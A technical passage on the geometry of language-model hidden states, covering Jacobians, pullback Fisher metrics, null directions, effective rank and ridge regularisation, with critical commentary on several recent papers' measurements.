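LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which is the same as multiplying by $C = I - \frac1d \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. If $s$ is the root-mean-square size of $Cx$ and $\hat c$ is the unit vector along it, the derivative is

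$$\frac{1}{s}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,(C - \hat c\, \hat c^\top)$$

LayerNorm therefore removes two directions, the one that raises all coordinates equally and the one along the centred state.

A direction that normalisation removes inside a layer still travels along the skip connection. Wang and colleagues point out that a step $v$ in such a direction satisfies $A_\ell v = v$. The final normalisation has no skip connection, so it removes directions completely, which is one source of the exact null directions of $G$.

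### Sensitivity is different from replaying a forward pass

People also call a second matrix a Jacobian of a language model, but it measures something different. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden observes that many models consist of operations of the form $M(x)\,x$, where the matrix $M(x)$ depends on the input $x$. RMSNorm has this form, with $M(x) = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)/r$. So does attention, whose weights depend on the input and multiply vectors that are linear in it. Golden runs the model once, freezes every $M(x)$ at its value from that run, and differentiates the resulting function. He calls the result the detached Jacobian.

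Multiplying the input embeddings by the detached Jacobian reproduces the model's output for that input. Golden reports relative errors below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian reproduces the output poorly because it describes how the output changes when the input changes.

RMSNorm shows the difference most clearly. The true derivative applied to $x$ gives zero, because lengthening $x$ doesn't change the output. The detached derivative applied to $x$ gives $n(x)$, the correct output, but using it to predict the effect of making $x$ 1 per cent longer would wrongly give an output 1 per cent longer.

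The gates in feed-forward layers behave similarly. The Swish function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, reaches its minimum near $x = -1.28$. The true derivative there is zero, but the detached derivative is $\sigma(-1.28)$, about 0.22.

Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input for which he computed it, not in its neighbourhood. The pullback metric measures the effect of small changes within that neighbourhood. Replacing $J$ with the detached matrix in $J^\top H J$ still gives a quadratic form with no negative eigenvalues, but half its value no longer approximates the KL divergence caused by a small change.

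### Jacobian spectra in trained models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed true Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They used hidden states from the last token of each of 1,000 WikiText passages. For OLMo, they repeated the computation at three points in training, including the randomly initialised network, to separate the effects of training from those of architecture.

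In Llama, the typical condition number of a layer's Jacobian is about $10^6$ in layers 0 to 4. It falls to between $10^2$ and $10^3$ in layers 5 to 19, then rises to between $10^5$ and $10^6$. The bound on the metric is therefore almost useless, since eight middle layers, each with a condition number of 100, would allow the condition number of $G$ to grow by a factor of $10^{32}$.

The correction $B_\ell$ is also large. Its Frobenius norm is 96 per cent of the norm of the whole layer Jacobian at the start of the network and 52 per cent near the end. The late layers are closer to the identity, but none of them makes only a slight adjustment to the metric.

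To see how the layers combine, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians from a given layer up to the last one to get a product $P$. They measured its effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of its squared singular values, normalised to sum to 1. These squared singular values are the eigenvalues of $P^\top P$, which would equal $G$ if there were no final normalisation and the output metric were the identity. Their measurement therefore separates the layers' contribution from the softmax's.

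The effective rank was about 436 out of 4,096 for Llama's last layer alone, but 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. For the product of Gemma's 42 layers, it was 5.9. In OLMo, the full product had an effective rank of about 326 before training and 42 after, so most of the concentration comes from training. The true gap may be larger because the researchers kept only 512 singular values while multiplying, which caps the untrained figure.

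When the effective rank is low, the other directions can still matter. A direction stretched a tenth as much as the leading one contributes only a hundredth as much to the effective rank calculation, but a step along it can still change the prediction. The figures of 6 or 7 are for a change at the first layer. The steepest loss of rank occurs in the early layers, so much of it doesn't affect a metric at a middle layer.

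To find out why the product is so concentrated, the researchers wrote each layer's Jacobian in Schur form, which splits it into a rotation of the coordinates, a diagonal holding its eigenvalues and a strictly triangular remainder. When they deleted the remainder but kept the eigenvalues fixed, the effective rank of Llama's full product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. When they doubled the remainder, it fell to 2.5. Eigenvalues are therefore a poor guide to what the later layers do to a step, because the pullback metric depends on how much $J$ stretches the step, which singular values measure.

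Fernando and Guitchounts took a hidden state from real text but, to simplify the calculation, passed it through each layer as if it were the only token. A lone token gives all its attention to itself whatever its state, so the derivative of its attention weights is zero. In real text, the token would divide its attention between itself and the earlier tokens, and changing its state would change those weights. The feed-forward step also receives a different input than it would in context. The differences between trained and untrained networks are probably real, but the exact ranks may not carry over to $J$ in a running model.

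Fernando and Guitchounts cite Golden's finding of very low rank in Llama 3.2 3B as agreeing with theirs. This is weaker support than it appears, because Golden calculated the rank from the detached Jacobian, which doesn't measure how perturbations spread.

### From one position to another

Let $h_s$ be the hidden state at position $s$, and let $p_t$ be the distribution over token $t+1$ predicted at position $t$. A language model's causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones, so $p_t$ depends on $h_s$ only if $s \le t$. Let $J_{t\leftarrow s}$ be the Jacobian of the final representation at $t$ with respect to $h_s$.

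When $t = s$, a change at position $s$ can reach $p_s$ only by staying at position $s$ through every layer. It can spread to later positions but cannot return from them, and it leaves the states at earlier positions unchanged. The recursion with $d \times d$ matrices is therefore exact for the next-token prediction, as long as each $A_\ell$ includes the effect of the state on its own attention weights.

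For a later position, only attention can carry the change across. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of the dynamics of reasoning models, notes that the feed-forward and normalisation Jacobians act on each token independently. Consider one attention head, and let $n_s$ be the normalised state at $s$. The head's output at position $t$ is $o_t = \sum_u a_{tu} U n_u$, where $a_{tu}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $u$ and $U$ combines the head's value and output matrices. For $s < t$, differentiating gives

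$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial n_s} = a_{ts}\, U \left( I + (n_s - \bar n_t)\, e_s^\top \right)$$

where $\bar n_t$ is the average of the states weighted by attention, and $e_s$ is the gradient, with respect to $n_s$, of the score that determines the attention from $t$ to $s$. The first term is the change in what the head copies from position $s$. The second is the change in how much it copies from there, at the expense of other positions. The detached Jacobian keeps only the first.

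Both terms contain the attention weight $a_{ts}$, so a position that gets almost no attention has almost no direct influence, unless $e_s$ is very large. But a large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence on the prediction. The matrix $U$ may turn the step into a change that doesn't affect the output of the remaining layers, or that shifts the logits of all likely tokens equally.

Over several layers, a change at position $s$ can reach position $t$ by many routes. It can go directly in one layer or pass through positions in between. Mudarisov and colleagues write the Jacobian as a sum over these routes, each contributing the product of the layer Jacobians along it. With 16 layers left and a distance of ten positions, there are more than three million routes, but automatic differentiation computes the sum without listing them.

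The recursion still holds if one stacks the states at all positions into a single vector, but for 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the Jacobian of one layer would have about 17 trillion entries. *Chaos in reason* avoids storing a full-sequence Jacobian by computing Jacobians one sub-block at a time.

### Which predictions to count

Defining a pullback metric requires choosing which state to change and which predictions to include. For a change at position $s$, there are three natural choices of predictions.

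The narrowest counts only the next token, as Wang and colleagues do:

$$G_{\text{next}} = J_{s\leftarrow s}^\top H_s\, J_{s\leftarrow s}$$

Here $H_s$ is the output Fisher matrix for the prediction at $s$. A wider choice keeps the following text fixed and adds up the effects on every prediction from $s$ to the end of the text:

$$G_{\text{text}} = \sum_{t \ge s} J_{t\leftarrow s}^\top H_t\, J_{t\leftarrow s}$$

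Half of this quadratic form approximates the sum of the KL divergences at those positions. No term can be negative, so a direction is null for the sum only if it is null for every prediction.

The widest choice compares the probabilities of whole continuations. The log-probability of a continuation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions over continuations therefore splits into a sum over positions:

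$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_{t \ge s} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p'_t)\right]$$

where $x$ is a continuation drawn from the unchanged model, and both $p_t$ and $p'_t$ are conditional on its tokens up to position $t$. The corresponding metric $G_{\text{seq}}$ is the average of $G_{\text{text}}$ over continuations drawn from the model.

A small example shows how the three differ. It uses the earlier two-token vocabulary, where only the first coordinate of $\lambda$ affects the prediction and $H$ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. At position $s$, the later layers change nothing, so $\lambda_s = h_s$. At position $s+1$, an attention head adds half of the second coordinate of $h_s$ to the first coordinate of the final representation, but only if token $s+1$ is the vocabulary's first token. Each token has probability one half at both positions. The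 table shows the effect of a step of 0.1 along the second coordinate of $h_s$.

| Predictions counted | Entry of $G$ for the second coordinate | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0 | 0 |
| Both predictions, text continues with the first token | 0.25 | 0.00125 |
| Both predictions, text continues with the second token | 0 | 0 |
| Distribution over two-token continuations | 0.125 | 0.000625 |

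The second coordinate is a null direction for the next token but affects the token after that. Similar cases should be common in real text. After the words "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is likely to be "is" or "was" wherever the tower stands, but a model's hidden state might already encode the location for use a few words later. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that a single hidden state carries information about tokens several positions ahead. An edit with a small length under $G_{\text{next}}$ may therefore still change the rest of a generated answer.

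Ollivier (2015), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks II*, distinguished between the last two choices for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. He was measuring changes to a network's parameters during training, not to its hidden states. He noted that if the training text starts with the letter a, a metric based on that text does not measure how a change affects sequences that start with b. The second and third rows of the table show the same thing.

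Ollivier chose the fixed-text version because its computation time is proportional to the length of the text, whereas the whole-sequence version requires summing over all possible sequences or a large random sample of them. He argued that the two versions should be close if the text is long and comes from the model, under reasonable assumptions about how the process behaves over time.

That argument is weaker for a hidden state. A change to a parameter acts at every position, so one long text contains many examples of its effect, but a change to one hidden state happens only once, so each continuation gives a single example. Averaging over continuations drawn from the model still gives $G_{\text{seq}}$, but a good estimate may need many of them.

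Interventions at several positions add a further complication. If someone adds the same vector $\delta$ to the hidden states at several positions, their effects on a later prediction combine before the metric squares them:

$$\delta^\top \Big(\sum_s J_{t\leftarrow s}\Big)^{\!\top} H_t \Big(\sum_s J_{t\leftarrow s}\Big)\, \delta$$

Adding up the squared lengths of the changes at each position gives a different number from the squared length of the combined change. If the change at one position raises a token's logit and the change at another lowers it by the same amount, the combined squared length can be zero even though each change alone would have a large one. Ollivier makes the same distinction for a parameter used at many time steps, and notes that adding separate squared effects accounts for fewer of the dependencies across time.

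*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) builds a "J-space" of directions from a Jacobian averaged over prompts, positions and later tokens. Opposite effects in different contexts cancel in this average, so, as Ostrow and colleagues show, it gives more weight to directions whose effect is consistent. $G$ squares the effect at a single state, so effects don't cancel across contexts.

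### A sensitivity score for each token

One can also fix a single prediction and ask which positions it is most sensitive to. Mudarisov and colleagues stack the states at all positions up to the target $t$ into one vector and build the pullback metric for the whole stack. The $d \times d$ block on the diagonal for position $s$ measures changes to that token's state alone. Their tokenwise score is the trace of this block, the sum of its diagonal entries:

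$$\kappa_{\ell,s} = \mathrm{tr}\left(J_{t\leftarrow s}^\top H_t\, J_{t\leftarrow s}\right)$$

The score is proportional to the average KL divergence that a short step in a random direction at that token causes. In the two-token example, if the text continues with the first token and the target is the prediction at $s+1$, position $s$ has a score of 0.25. Position $s+1$ has a score of 1 if its own state passes to the output unchanged.

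The score is zero for any position that cannot influence the target through the remaining layers, a property that Mudarisov and colleagues call causal support. This excludes little in a model with ordinary causal attention, because every earlier position can reach the target directly as long as one attention step remains. It excludes more with sliding-window attention, where each position attends only to the last $w$ positions, including itself. With $m$ such layers left, a change can travel at most $m(w-1)$ positions forward.

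For positions that can reach the target, the sum over routes gives an upper bound on the score. If every route from a token to the target passes through weak layer Jacobians, and there aren't too many routes, the score must be small. As with the condition number, the converse doesn't hold. A small score doesn't imply weak routes, because strong routes can cancel each other or produce changes that don't affect the softmax output.

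Mudarisov and colleagues use the score to choose which token updates to prune, as an alternative to ranking tokens by attention. Unlike attention weights, the score includes the effect of the copied information on the prediction. But it treats all directions at a token equally, so a token with one very sensitive direction can have the same score as a token with many mildly sensitive ones. Like the eigenvalues of $G$, it also depends on the coordinates of the hidden state. Because it covers one token at a time, it omits the off-diagonal blocks of the metric, which determine whether changes at two tokens reinforce or cancel each other.

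## Rank deficiency: directions that do not change the prediction

A null direction of $G$ has eigenvalue zero, and a small step along it leaves the prediction unchanged to first order. A near-null direction has a positive eigenvalue so small that a step of ordinary length barely changes the prediction. Exact null directions come from the architecture, and a typical language model has only one or two. Near-null directions are far more numerous and arise because most tokens have almost no probability and because the later layers shrink some steps much more than others.

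### Exact null directions

The quadratic form $v^\top G v$ is the variance, over tokens drawn from the prediction, of the rates at which their logits change. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so this variance is zero only if all $V$ logits change at the same rate. The set of exactly null directions therefore doesn't depend on the values of the probabilities. Mudarisov and colleagues define these directions from the Jacobian alone, after subtracting the mean logit.

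Making $V$ rates equal imposes $V-1$ linear conditions on the $d$ entries of $v$. If there are fewer conditions than entries, some null directions must exist, so the rank of $G$ is at most $\min(d, V-1)$. In the two-token example from the first section, one condition on two entries left one null direction. Language models have more conditions than entries. GPT-2 Small, with 50,257 tokens and 768 entries, has about 65 conditions per entry, so the size of its vocabulary doesn't force any direction to be null.

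The later layers could still remove directions. Wang and colleagues prove that $v$ is null at layer $\ell$ exactly when $A_\ell v$ is null at layer $\ell+1$. If $A_\ell$ is invertible, both layers have the same number of independent null directions. Normalisation inside a layer doesn't add null directions, because of the skip connection.

The final normalisation has no skip connection, so the directions it removes are null. If $x$ is the state after the last layer, the Jacobian $N$ of a final RMSNorm satisfies $Nx = 0$, so the metric's rank is at most $d-1$. A final LayerNorm removes two directions, so the metric's rank in GPT-2 Small is at most 766.

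In practice, normalisation adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the mean square $m$ of the state before taking the square root, so $Nx$ is $n(x)$ times $\epsilon/(m+\epsilon)$ instead of zero. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $m = 1$, this factor is about $10^{-5}$. The metric contains its square, about $10^{-10}$, which is indistinguishable from zero for most purposes.

At a middle layer, a step along the null direction is one that the later layers turn into a multiple of $x$, the input to the final normalisation. This usually isn't the direction of the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is $(1, 0)$ and the only remaining layer adds the fixed vector $(0, 1)$, so that $x = (1, 1)$. Lengthening the hidden state by 10 per cent changes $x$ to $(1.1, 1)$, which points in a different direction and generally gives a different prediction. The null direction is $(1, 1)$, the same as the original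 $x$.

### When a few tokens hold most of the probability

Suppose a set $S$ of $k$ tokens holds nearly all the probability and the other tokens share a small remainder $\varepsilon$. The covariance of the unembedding rows splits into a part within each group and a part between them:

$$H = (1-\varepsilon)\,C_S + \varepsilon\,C_{\text{rest}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

Here $C_S$ and $C_{\text{rest}}$ are the covariances within the two groups, and $\Delta$ is the difference between their average rows. The matrix $C_S$ has rank at most $k-1$, because $k$ points span at most $k-1$ dimensions around their average. The other two terms shrink with $\varepsilon$. If every row outside $S$ lies within $R$ of the average row of $S$, then at most $k-1$ eigenvalues of $H$ exceed $\varepsilon R^2$. The same argument works for $G$ with $J^\top w_i$ in place of each row $w_i$.

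For example, if a model gives "run", "runs" and "ran" a combined probability of 0.99, a step can shift probability among them in two independent ways. Any other shift involves tokens in the remaining 1 per cent. If a single token has probability 0.99, $k-1$ is zero and all the eigenvalues of $G$ are small. Their relative sizes then depend on how the remaining 1 per cent is spread, so a very confident prediction doesn't always give a steep spectrum.

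The later layers also affect the near-null directions. Wang and colleagues show that if a layer stretches every unit vector by a factor between $s$ and $S$, it multiplies each eigenvalue, taken in order of size, by a factor between $s^2$ and $S^2$. They point out that a layer with $S < 1$ can push more directions below a fixed threshold. But the layer concentrates the spectrum only if it stretches some directions more than others. A layer that halves every step divides all the eigenvalues by four, so their ratios stay the same even as more of them fall below the threshold.

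### Different states at distance zero

If every small step along a path is null, the path has length zero, so its endpoints are at distance zero even if they are different vectors. For example, in a model with RMSNorm, the states $x$ and $2x$ after the last layer are at distance zero. A distance function that allows this is called a pseudometric. Treating all states at distance zero from one another as a single point turns it into an ordinary metric. According to Mudarisov and colleagues, if the rank is $r$ throughout a neighbourhood, the states there form surfaces on which the prediction is constant, and $r$ coordinates are enough to distinguish the surfaces.

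Two states can give the same prediction and still be a nonzero distance apart. Suppose a network outputs the square of a single hidden number. The states $1$ and $-1$ give the same output, but every path between them passes through $0$, so the output changes along the path.

In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2025) follow null directions to find different inputs that produce the same output. Their SiMEC algorithm computes the pullback metric at the current input embeddings, picks a random eigenvector with eigenvalue zero and takes a step along it. It then recomputes the metric, because the null directions may have changed, and repeats. The default step length is $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, steps along eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, twice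 as far each time, to reach inputs with different outputs.

Benfenati and colleagues pull back the Euclidean metric on the outputs instead of the Fisher metric. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, the exact null directions are the same, because both metrics are zero along a direction exactly when no probability changes to first order, but the other eigenvalues differ. Their classifiers have many more null directions than a language model does. A network that classifies images of digits has only ten outputs, so at most ten independent directions in its input space can be non-null.

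Their proofs assume that each layer is a linear map followed by a smooth function with a smooth inverse. They extend this to transformers because the components are smooth, but a smooth function may not have an inverse. GELU, the activation function in many transformers, has none because it falls before it rises. Attention doesn't fit the assumed form either, because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The rank may therefore change from one input to another, and the surfaces of constant output may not be as regular as the theorems require.

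Straight steps also drift off a curved surface. If the output is $h_1^2 + h_2^2$, states with equal output form circles. At $(1, 0)$ the largest eigenvalue is 4, so the default step length is 0.5, and a step along the tangent raises the output from 1 to 1.25. Smaller steps drift less but need more iterations to cover the same distance.

Benfenati and colleagues ran both algorithms for 1,000 iterations on eight sentences, using a version of BERT trained to detect hate speech. They decoded the altered embeddings into words, put these into the sentences and classified the results. Some of the sentences produced with SiMEC changed class, but in those cases the probability of the original class stayed roughly constant and was higher than with SiMExp. The experiment can't show whether drift or decoding errors caused the class changes, because replacing an embedding with an actual word also changes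 it substantially.

The method is slow because finding the eigenvectors of an $n \times n$ matrix takes time proportional to $n^3$. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, 1,000 iterations took an average of 339 seconds for an image in a four-layer vision transformer and 7,089 seconds for a sentence in BERT. In 339 seconds, a method based on random perturbations produced up to 36,000 images, but an average of only 19 remained after the researchers discarded the nearly uniform ones.

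They also used the largest eigenvalue for each token as a measure of its importance. On a set of annotated hate speech, these scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.707 with human judgements, against 0.700 for an existing method called Relevancy. With standard deviations above 0.3, this difference is weak evidence that their method is more effective, though the researchers consider it proof.

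### Inverting a metric that has no inverse

Using the metric to turn the gradient $q$ of a concept score into a step requires $G^{-1}q$. In terms of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$,

$$G^{-1}q = \sum_i \frac{u_i^\top q}{\lambda_i}\,u_i$$

This is undefined if any eigenvalue is zero. If some eigenvalues are tiny, small errors in $q$ or $G$ along their eigenvectors can dominate the result.

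The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse $G^\dagger$ leaves out the terms with zero eigenvalues. This does not affect the concept score if the score is a difference between logits, because all logits change equally along a null direction. Many steps then produce the same change in the score and, to second order, the same size of change in the prediction. The pseudoinverse gives the step with the smallest Euclidean length. Wang and colleagues note that the quadratic approximation does not capture the effects of null directions beyond second order, which is a reason to leave them out.

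Near-null directions are harder to handle because a numerical calculation requires choosing a cutoff below which eigenvalues count as zero. The pseudoinverse multiplies a component by a very large number if its eigenvalue is just above the cutoff, and discards the component if its eigenvalue is just below. A small change in the cutoff can therefore change the step drastically.

A smoother remedy, called Tikhonov regularisation or a ridge, replaces $G$ with $G + \alpha I$ for some positive $\alpha$. Every eigenvalue is then at least $\alpha$, so the matrix has an inverse. The ridge also biases the step, shrinking its component along $u_i$ to $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$ of the exact value. With eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 and $\alpha = 2$, the components are 80, 67, 50, 33 and 33 per cent of their exact values. As $\alpha$ grows, the direction of the step approaches that of $q$, which is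 the direction a Euclidean metric would give.

If $q$ has no component in the null directions and $m$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue, Wang and colleagues bound the total bias by

$$\big\|(G+\alpha I)^{-1}q - G^\dagger q\big\| \le \frac{\alpha}{m(m+\alpha)}\,\|q\|$$

The bound is useful when $\alpha$ is much smaller than $m$. In the experiments, however, $\alpha$ is the median positive eigenvalue, which is usually much larger than $m$. At least half of the directions with positive eigenvalues then keep at most half of their exact component. This choice may be sensible because those directions are the most vulnerable to noise, but the theorem doesn't show that the resulting bias is small.

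They tie $\alpha$ to the spectrum so that the units of the hidden state don't matter. Multiplying every hidden state by $t$ divides $G$ by $t^2$ and $q$ by $t$. The median eigenvalue also shrinks by $t^2$, so

$$\left(t^{-2}G + t^{-2}\alpha I\right)^{-1} t^{-1}q = t\,(G+\alpha I)^{-1}q$$

The regularised step becomes $t$ times as long, just like the hidden states. A fixed $\alpha$ would instead give a different step after the change of units.

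This works only for uniform rescaling. If the coordinates stretch by different amounts, the identity matrix in $G+\alpha I$ doesn't transform like a metric, so the step again depends on the coordinates. The pseudoinverse has the same problem because it relies on Euclidean length. Replacing $I$ with the inverse covariance of the hidden states over a dataset, if it exists, would avoid this because that matrix transforms like $G$, but the results would then depend on the dataset.

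The median is also taken over different sets of eigenvalues in different models. For GPT-2 Small, it covers the whole spectrum, which Wang and colleagues found to fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so $\alpha$ is around a millionth of the largest eigenvalue or less. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, it covers only the leading directions that their approximation kept. In Llama-3-8B, the largest of these eigenvalues is typically about 4,000 to 12,000 times the smallest, so $\alpha$ is a much larger fraction of the largest eigenvalue than in GPT-2 Small. The same rule therefore regularises the larger models much more strongly.

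### Three definitions of effective rank

The rank of a matrix counts every nonzero eigenvalue equally, so it is a poor summary of a spectrum with a long tail of tiny values. An effective rank gives less weight to smaller eigenvalues. Papers on $G$ use three definitions of effective rank. In the formulas, $\tilde\lambda_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is eigenvalue $i$'s share of the trace.

| Measure | Formula | Eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | Confident prediction |
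|---|---|---|---|
| Trace effective rank | $\sum_i \lambda_i / \lambda_{\max}$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | $\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$ | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Entropy effective rank | $\exp\left(-\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \log \tilde\lambda_i\right)$ | 3.7 | 64 |
| Ordinary rank | number of nonzero $\lambda_i$ | 5 | 1,000 |

All three equal $d$ if the eigenvalues are all the same and 1 if only one is nonzero. The trace effective rank is never larger than the participation ratio, which is never larger than the entropy effective rank.

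The last column shows how much the measures can differ. It uses a vocabulary of 1,001 tokens, where one token has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest equally. To keep the calculation simple, the metric is the logit Fisher matrix itself. It has one eigenvalue of about 0.0099 and a tail of 999 eigenvalues of 0.00001, so the tail makes up about half of the trace. The number of directions in the tail has almost no effect on the first two measures, but it does affect the entropy effective rank.

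Papers measure effective rank differently, so comparing their results requires care. Wang and colleagues report the entropy effective rank of $G$ but prove their layer-by-layer bound for the trace effective rank, and they acknowledge that the bound doesn't apply directly to the reported values. Mudarisov and colleagues use the participation ratio.

### Measured spectra

Wang and colleagues computed the full spectrum of $G$ in 100 contexts at each of four layers of GPT-2 Small. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they used a randomised decomposition that keeps 50 leading directions. The table gives the median entropy effective rank, with the range of the middle half of cases in brackets.

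| Model | Layer | Entropy effective rank | Share of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small ($d = 768$) | 3 | 18.2 (14.0–25.4) | 2.4% |
| | 6 | 28.6 (20.7–41.7) | 3.7% |
| | 9 | 116.5 (39.3–151.5) | 15.2% |
| | 11 | 131.0 (51.7–154.3) | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B ($d = 4{,}096$) | 8 | 4.25 (2.58–7.67) | 0.10% |
| | 16 | 5.63 (2.91–11.22) | 0.14% |
| | 24 | 4.45 (2.60–11.96) | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B ($d = 4{,}096$) | 6 | 3.15 (2.06–5.14) | 0.08% |
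| | 18 | 4.54 (2.28–6.64) | 0.11% |
| | 27 | 6.07 (2.91–9.67) | 0.15% |

The GPT-2 figures are the most reliable, because they don't depend on a choice of subspace. They also give the participation ratio indirectly. The relative Frobenius distance from $G$ to the nearest multiple of the identity, which is over 97 per cent at every layer, satisfies

$$\min_c \frac{\|G - cI\|_F}{\|G\|_F} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\mathrm{PR}(G)}{d}}$$

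where $\mathrm{PR}(G)$ is the participation ratio. The reported distances of 0.996, 0.994, 0.978 and 0.980 correspond to participation ratios of about 6, 9, 33 and 30. By this measure the metric is about four times as concentrated as the entropy figures suggest at layer 11, and the spectrum no longer broadens between layers 9 and 11.

Both measures are much lower at layer 3 than at layer 11. If the layers in between have invertible Jacobians, the number of exact null directions is the same at both depths, so the difference must come from near-null directions. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion. It also fits Fernando and Guitchounts's finding that the product of layer Jacobians has lower effective rank when it includes more layers, though they studied other models and left out the softmax.

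The 8B figures need more caution because they describe only the spectrum within the retained subspace, so they could not have exceeded the number of retained directions. This method could not have produced the median of 131 found for GPT-2 Small at layer 11, because it retains fewer directions than that. The paper infers from the low effective ranks that the subspace contains essentially all of the metric's mass, but a measurement inside the subspace can't show how much lies outside it.

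Even a small share of the trace outside the subspace could raise the effective rank considerably. Suppose the entropy effective rank inside the subspace is 4.25, the median at layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, and the directions outside it hold 10 per cent of the trace. In the extreme case where that 10 per cent is spread evenly, the full entropy effective rank is about 12. With 30 per cent outside, also spread evenly, it is about 61. Both are small next to 4,096, so the metric would still be far from Euclidean, but the claim that 8B models have a much more concentrated metric than GPT-2 Small would be in doubt. Comparing the sum of the retained eigenvalues with an independent estimate of the trace would show how much of the trace lies outside the subspace.

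The choice of text may also have lowered the 8B values, which come from the steering experiments. Wang and colleagues limited those experiments to positions where the three most likely next tokens were all relevant verb forms and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. Probability can shift among three tokens in only two independent ways, so this selection itself tends to lower the effective rank. The GPT-2 spectra cover 100 contexts per layer, while the steering experiments on that model used 150. The paper's table doesn't give the selection rule for the 100, so the two sets of models may differ in the type of text as well as the method.

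Rounding error may affect GPT-2's condition numbers, which stay between $10^7$ and $10^8$ at all four layers. The exact null directions make this more likely, because the final LayerNorm gives the true spectrum at least two eigenvalues that are practically zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, these would come out as tiny positive or negative numbers, typically around $10^{-7}$ of the largest eigenvalue. Using the smallest positive one would give a condition number of roughly the observed size at any depth. Wang and colleagues treat the stability of the condition number as a real property of GPT-2 that sets it apart from the larger models. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic would test this. Rounding error would barely change the effective ranks, because eigenvalues this small contribute little to them.

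The paper's explanation for the deepest 8B layers also doesn't match its data. It attributes the metric's smaller benefit there partly to the effective rank falling to single digits. But in its table, the median effective rank is in single digits at every 8B layer. The median is highest at the deepest layer tested in Qwen3-8B and hardly changes with depth in Llama-3-8B. The condition number does fall with depth, but that is a different property of the spectrum.

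Mudarisov and colleagues studied ordinary text, using ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They estimated the participation ratio at each layer for predictions at positions sampled from the second half of each passage. It grew gradually with depth, especially in the middle and later layers, but stayed far below the hidden dimension. The low ranks are therefore unlikely to result only from selecting verb contexts. The participation ratio largely ignores long tails of small eigenvalues, so these estimates are less informative about them. Their appendix also describes averaging the metric over examples, which can raise the effective rank. If two contexts each have one sensitive direction, and the directions are perpendicular and equally sensitive, the averaged metric has a participation ratio of 2.

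### Steps inside and outside the leading directions

In the perturbation test described in the first section, steps in the leading directions changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more than equally long steps in other directions. Mudarisov and colleagues call the span of the leading eigenvectors the observable subspace and everything perpendicular to it the null subspace. Steps in the null subspace can still change the prediction, because it contains every direction outside the leading group, including some with moderate eigenvalues. To second order, a step $\delta$ in it can cause a KL divergence of up to $\tfrac12 \lambda_{k+1}\|\delta\|^2$, where $k$ is the number of leading eigenvectors.

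The null subspace can hold a substantial share of the trace even if a random step there produces a divergence two orders of magnitude smaller than one in the observable subspace. A large gap therefore doesn't show that the null subspace is unimportant. The expected divergence from a random step in a subspace is proportional to the average eigenvalue there. Suppose $d$ is 4,096, the observable subspace has 50 dimensions, and each subspace holds half of the trace. The average eigenvalue is then 81 times as large in the observable subspace, because the null subspace's half is spread over 4,046 directions. If the observable subspace holds 90 per cent of the trace, the ratio is about 730.

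The gap typically widened towards the last layers, even though the participation ratio also grew. Both can happen when more observable directions become sensitive. If only one of 50 observable directions is very sensitive, a random step in the observable subspace usually has only a small component along it. If 30 are just as sensitive, the average eigenvalue and the expected effect of the step are both about 30 times as large, while the null subspace may not have changed.

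## Where the second-order approximation fails

The quadratic form $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$ approximates the KL divergence caused by a small step $\delta$, and its relative error generally grows with the step. Edits that visibly change a model's output are often large enough for this error to matter. The error arises because the output Fisher matrix changes with the prediction and the Jacobian of the later layers changes with the hidden state.

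### The cubic term

To find the leading error, carry each expansion one order further. The final representation moves by

$$\Delta\lambda = J\delta + \tfrac12 f''[\delta,\delta] + O(\|\delta\|^3)$$

where the vector $f''[\delta,\delta]$ contains the second derivative of each coordinate of $\lambda$ along $\delta$. The log-partition function $\psi$ also has a third-order term, $\tfrac16\psi'''[\Delta\lambda,\Delta\lambda,\Delta\lambda]$, where

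$$\psi'''[v,v,v] = \sum_i p_i\left((w_i-\bar w)^\top v\right)^3$$

Substituting the first expansion into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta + \tfrac16\,\psi'''[J\delta,J\delta,J\delta] + \tfrac12\,(J\delta)^\top H f''[\delta,\delta] + O(\|\delta\|^4)$$

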